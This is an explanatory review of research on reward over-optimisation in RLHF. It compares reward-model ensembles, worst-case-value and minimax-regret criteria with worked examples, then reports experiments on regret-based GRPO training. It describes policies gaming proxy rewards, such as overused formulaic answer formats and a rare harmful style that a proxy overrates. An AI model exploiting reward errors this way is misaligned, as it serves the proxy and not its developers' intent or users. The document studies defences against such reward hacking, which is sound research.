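A common defence is to train several reward models on the same comparisons and distrust answers on which their scores disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five models that differed only in their random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

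The minimum and the variance penalty prevented over-optimisation in best-of-N sampling up to N = 12,500, even with a quarter of the training labels flipped. With flipped labels, the final gold score was up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, these two rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the gold score.

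Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that taking the minimum of the reward models' scores worked less well than the other ways of combining them. They also found that ensembles work better if the members differ in pretraining, not just fine-tuning. Even these ensembles did not eliminate reward hacking, because their members shared some mistakes. For example, assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic answer formats, and all the reward models gave those answers high scores.

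*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that an ensemble approaches the performance of the gold reward as members are added, provided their errors are unbiased. If the members share errors, adding more does not remove the problem.

The minimum also has the zero-point problem of worst-case value. Comparisons only measure differences between answers to the same prompt, so adding 10 to all of one model's scores for a prompt changes none of its predictions. But that model's scores will then almost never be the minimum. Eisenstein and colleagues correct for this by adding a training term that pulls the scores of each compared pair towards zero. Max regret over the ensemble would not need this correction, because it depends only on differences.

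Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three ways of combining scores from a single formula. They treat the reward of an answer as a random variable r and replace it with

$$\tilde r = -\lambda \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\lambda}\right]$$

This is the minimum, over distributions of r that an adversary could choose, of the expected reward plus λ times the KL divergence from the original distribution. It approaches the mean of r as λ grows and the minimum of r as λ approaches zero. If r is normally distributed, it is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2λ. For simplicity, λ has the same value here as in the policy's KL penalty, although the two could differ.

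Suppose eight of ten reward models give an answer a score of 2 and the other two give it −2. The mean is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| λ | Exact formula | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |

In the last row, the variance penalty gives a score far below the lowest score from any of the models. The formula is also reliable only if the spread of scores reflects their likely error, which it would not if the models shared a mistake. Hahami and colleagues offer theory but no experiments.

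All these rules give each answer one adjusted score that does not depend on the policy. Regret cannot be expressed as such a score, because the regret an alternative answer can cause depends on how often the policy already gives it.

### A budget for reward errors

Wang and colleagues consider one prompt at a time and treat its possible answers as a list. The proxy gives answer i reward r̂_i, and the policy gives it probability π_i. The plausible set contains every list of rewards whose absolute differences from the proxy's rewards add up to at most δ. Wang and colleagues start from uncertainty about a distribution of users' rewards, measured by Wasserstein distance, but only the average reward affects the return. Treating prompts separately is exact if the policy can answer each one independently. A real language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so the theory is an approximation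 in that case.

To create the most regret, an adversary adds the whole budget to one answer. If it adds δ to answer i, the best return rises by δ but the policy's own return rises by only δπ_i. The max regret is therefore

$$\max_i\left[\hat r_i - \pi\cdot\hat r + \delta(1-\pi_i)\right]$$

To minimize the policy's value, the adversary instead subtracts the budget δ from the estimated reward of the policy's most likely answer, so the worst-case value is π · r̂ − δ max_i π_i.

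Suppose three answers have proxy rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and the budget is 2:

| Policy | Probabilities | Proxy return | Worst-case value | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the top answer | 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Minimax regret | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 2.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Best worst-case value | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Maximising worst-case value leads to more regret here than ignoring the uncertainty does. If the top answer is really worth 5, a policy that chooses it only half the time loses 1.5.

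Which policy does best depends on the proxy's mistake. The next table shows each policy's regret for different true rewards:

| True rewards | Always the top answer | Minimax regret | Best worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 0 (no mistake) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 5, 2, 0 (top answer underrated) | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 1, 2, 0 (top answer overrated) | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The last row is the case that matters most in over-optimisation, and there the more conservative criterion does better.

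### How the policy changes with the budget

The minimax regret policy has a simple form, which Wang and colleagues compare to filling a container with water. With the answers in order of proxy reward, each answer after the first gets a probability of

$$\pi_i = \frac{\max(\hat r_i - t,\ 0)}{\delta}$$

and the top answer gets the rest. The threshold t is the lowest value that satisfies two conditions. The amounts by which proxy rewards exceed t must add up to at most δ, and so must the amounts by which the answers above t fall short of the top answer. In the example t is 1.5, so the second answer gets 0.5/2 = 0.25.

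As the budget grows, the threshold falls and the policy includes more answers:

| Budget | Minimax regret | Best worst-case value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 4 | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 10 | 0.47, 0.37, 0.17 | 0.33 each |
| 100 | 0.35, 0.34, 0.32 | 0.33 each |

Maximising worst-case value always divides the probability equally among some number of top answers. Minimising worst-case regret still gives better answers more probability, but it also approaches a random choice. For a language model, choosing uniformly among all possible answers would produce random strings of text.

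The budget also has to cover the total error across all possible answers, which can be enormous. Suppose there are a million answers with proxy rewards spread evenly from 0 to 3, and each reward may be off by 0.01. The total budget is then 10,000, and both criteria spread probability over about 82,000 answers. Compared with always choosing the top answer, minimax regret gives up about 0.08 of proxy reward and worst-case value about 0.12. When many answers are nearly as good as the best, the two criteria can therefore give up similar amounts of proxy reward.

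### Two comparisons of the guarantees

Wang and colleagues prove that if the true reward ranks answers in the same order as the proxy, the minimax regret policy has at least as high a true return as the policy with the best worst-case value. For any number k, the minimax regret policy also gives the k best answers at least as much total probability as the other policy does. When the rankings agree, though, always choosing the top answer is even better than either policy. The theorem shows that the minimax regret policy loses less return to caution when caution is unnecessary, but not that it protects better when the proxy ranks answers wrongly.

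Their other comparison covers different prompts together and allows larger errors on answers that were rare in the reward model's data. Let μ(y) be the share of answer y in those data, and suppose the proxy's average error over them is at most ε. Let π\* be the best policy under the true reward, among those within some allowed distance of the starting model. For a single prompt, the regret relative to π\* is at most

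$$2\varepsilon \max_y \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\mu(y)} \ \text{ for worst-case value}, \qquad 2\varepsilon \max_{g}\max_y \frac{|g(y)-\pi^*(y)|}{\mu(y)} \ \text{ for minimax regret}$$

where g can be any allowed policy that is optimal under some plausible reward. The regret bound is smaller if all such policies behave much like π\*, because whatever they have in common cancels out. Wang and colleagues use this to explain why guarantees for worst-case value can be looser.

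But worst-case value can also have the tighter bound. For the chatbot whose proxy overrates harmful answers in a rare style, ε is 0.0011 and the best policy always refuses. If every policy is allowed, the bound for worst-case value is about 0.004. The bound for minimax regret is 2.2, which is useless because regret cannot exceed 1.

The policies differ as much as they did with the correlation-based set. The worst-case-value policy almost always refuses, while the minimax-regret policy often uses the rare style because its reward could be 2.2. Minimax regret is therefore dangerous if the plausible set allows very high rewards for unfamiliar answers.

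### Turning regret into a training bonus

Apart from a constant, minimising max regret means maximising

$$\pi\cdot\hat r - \max_i(\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i)$$

Giving more probability to the answer with the highest r̂_i − δπ_i lowers the second term. The effect on training is the same as raising that answer's reward by δ. Worst-case value has the opposite effect, because it subtracts δ from the reward of the most likely answer, however good that answer is.

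In the three-answer example, a policy that always gives the top answer triggers a bonus of 2 for the second answer, whose reward rises to 4. The policy then moves towards the second answer until it reaches the 0.75 and 0.25 mixture, where the two answers tie for the bonus. If the second answer gets the bonus three times in four, both answers have an average reward of 3.5. No fixed reward can make a mixture the only optimal policy, but this bonus changes with the policy and can keep the policy at the mixture.

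A language model has far too many possible answers for anyone to find the one that should get the bonus. Wang and colleagues therefore build on GRPO, a standard training method that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Their "hard" variant gives the whole bonus to one answer in the group. The "soft" variant shares it out, aiming for shares proportional to

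$$\exp\left((\hat r_i - \delta\pi_i)/\tau\right)$$

where a higher temperature τ spreads the bonus more evenly.

Sharing the bonus avoids giving all of it to one noisy sample, but it also weakens the hedge. At τ = 2, the value used in the main experiment, the exact soft objective for the three-answer example always picks the top answer. The second answer's bonus is only about 0.4 larger than the top answer's, too little to close a gap of 1.

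The practical formula rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1 within each group, which makes it sensitive to unlikely samples. Suppose a group has 16 answers with equal proxy rewards, one of them a million times less likely than the others. With a budget of 40, every bonus in the group is below 0.0001. Answers of up to 128 tokens, the limit in the experiments, can easily differ this much in probability, so the correction may be much weaker than one would expect from the budget.

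The reward model is likely to make larger errors as the policy moves away from its starting point. Wang and colleagues support this with a bound on the average error under the trained policy. The bound grows with the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy, so they also test a budget that grows in proportion to an estimate of that divergence.

### Results on a small model

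The policy was a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, trained for 300 updates with 16 answers per prompt. The proxy agreed with a larger, held-out reward model on 85.7% of answer pairs. The table shows each method's highest average gain on the held-out model over five seeds, with the proxy gain and KL divergence at that point. PPO is another standard training method, which learns to predict rewards instead of comparing answers within a group.

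| Method | Peak gain, held-out model | Proxy gain at peak | KL at peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret, soft with growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| Regret, hard | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

Worst-case value had the smallest gain, 38% below GRPO's. The difference between regret's 1.43 and worst-case value's 0.79 probably overstates the effect of the criterion, because worst-case value ran with a fixed budget. The hard variant of regret is a closer comparison, and its 1.17 is still much better than worst-case value's result. But it is below both ordinary training methods, so regret beat ordinary training only with the softer bonus and the growing budget.

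Tuning may explain part of that advantage. Wang and colleagues tried 20 combinations of settings for the soft version with a growing budget, scored by the stronger reward model, and describe no similar search for the rival methods. They also suggest setting the initial budget by measuring how far the proxy's scores are from the stronger model's. Both steps use the stronger model, which a developer could train on directly if it were available. Without it, the developer would need another way to choose the settings.

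The bonus might also help by improving optimisation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that PPO and GRPO achieve much less reward than is theoretically possible at a given KL divergence, even when the reward is exactly right. A bonus for good but unlikely answers could recover some of the missing reward without protecting against errors in the reward itself.

The ensemble results do not contradict the earlier successes, because the ensemble's members were different reward models from the single proxy. None of the methods used an explicit KL penalty, the usual safeguard, so the experiment does not show whether regret training works better than that penalty.

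All the methods performed similarly when the proxy agreed with the held-out model on 95.2% of pairs. When it agreed on only 73.6%, over-optimisation was more severe and the methods differed more. The final evaluation always used another reward model, so if people disagree with that model about an answer, the experiment counts the model's mistake as quality.

The growing budget may also be too large for the theory to offer much guidance. The formula multiplies the KL divergence by 10, which gives a budget of about 320 at the best point, compared with 40 in the fixed-budget runs. For a group of 16 answers with proxy rewards within 2 points of their average, the exact minimax regret policy at a budget of 320 chooses almost at random, giving each answer a probability between 5.6% and 6.9%.

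No test of this method on a larger model appears to have been published by early December 2026. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) analyses regret when a system selects among sampled answers without further training. *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training* (Zang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) is closer in name, but its uncertainty is about which data source the model handles worst at each point in training. It compares the model's highest loss on any source with the lowest maximum loss that a single model could achieve across the sources. Within each step this is worst-case value, so a source that is hard for every model can dominate training even when the model can improve little on it.
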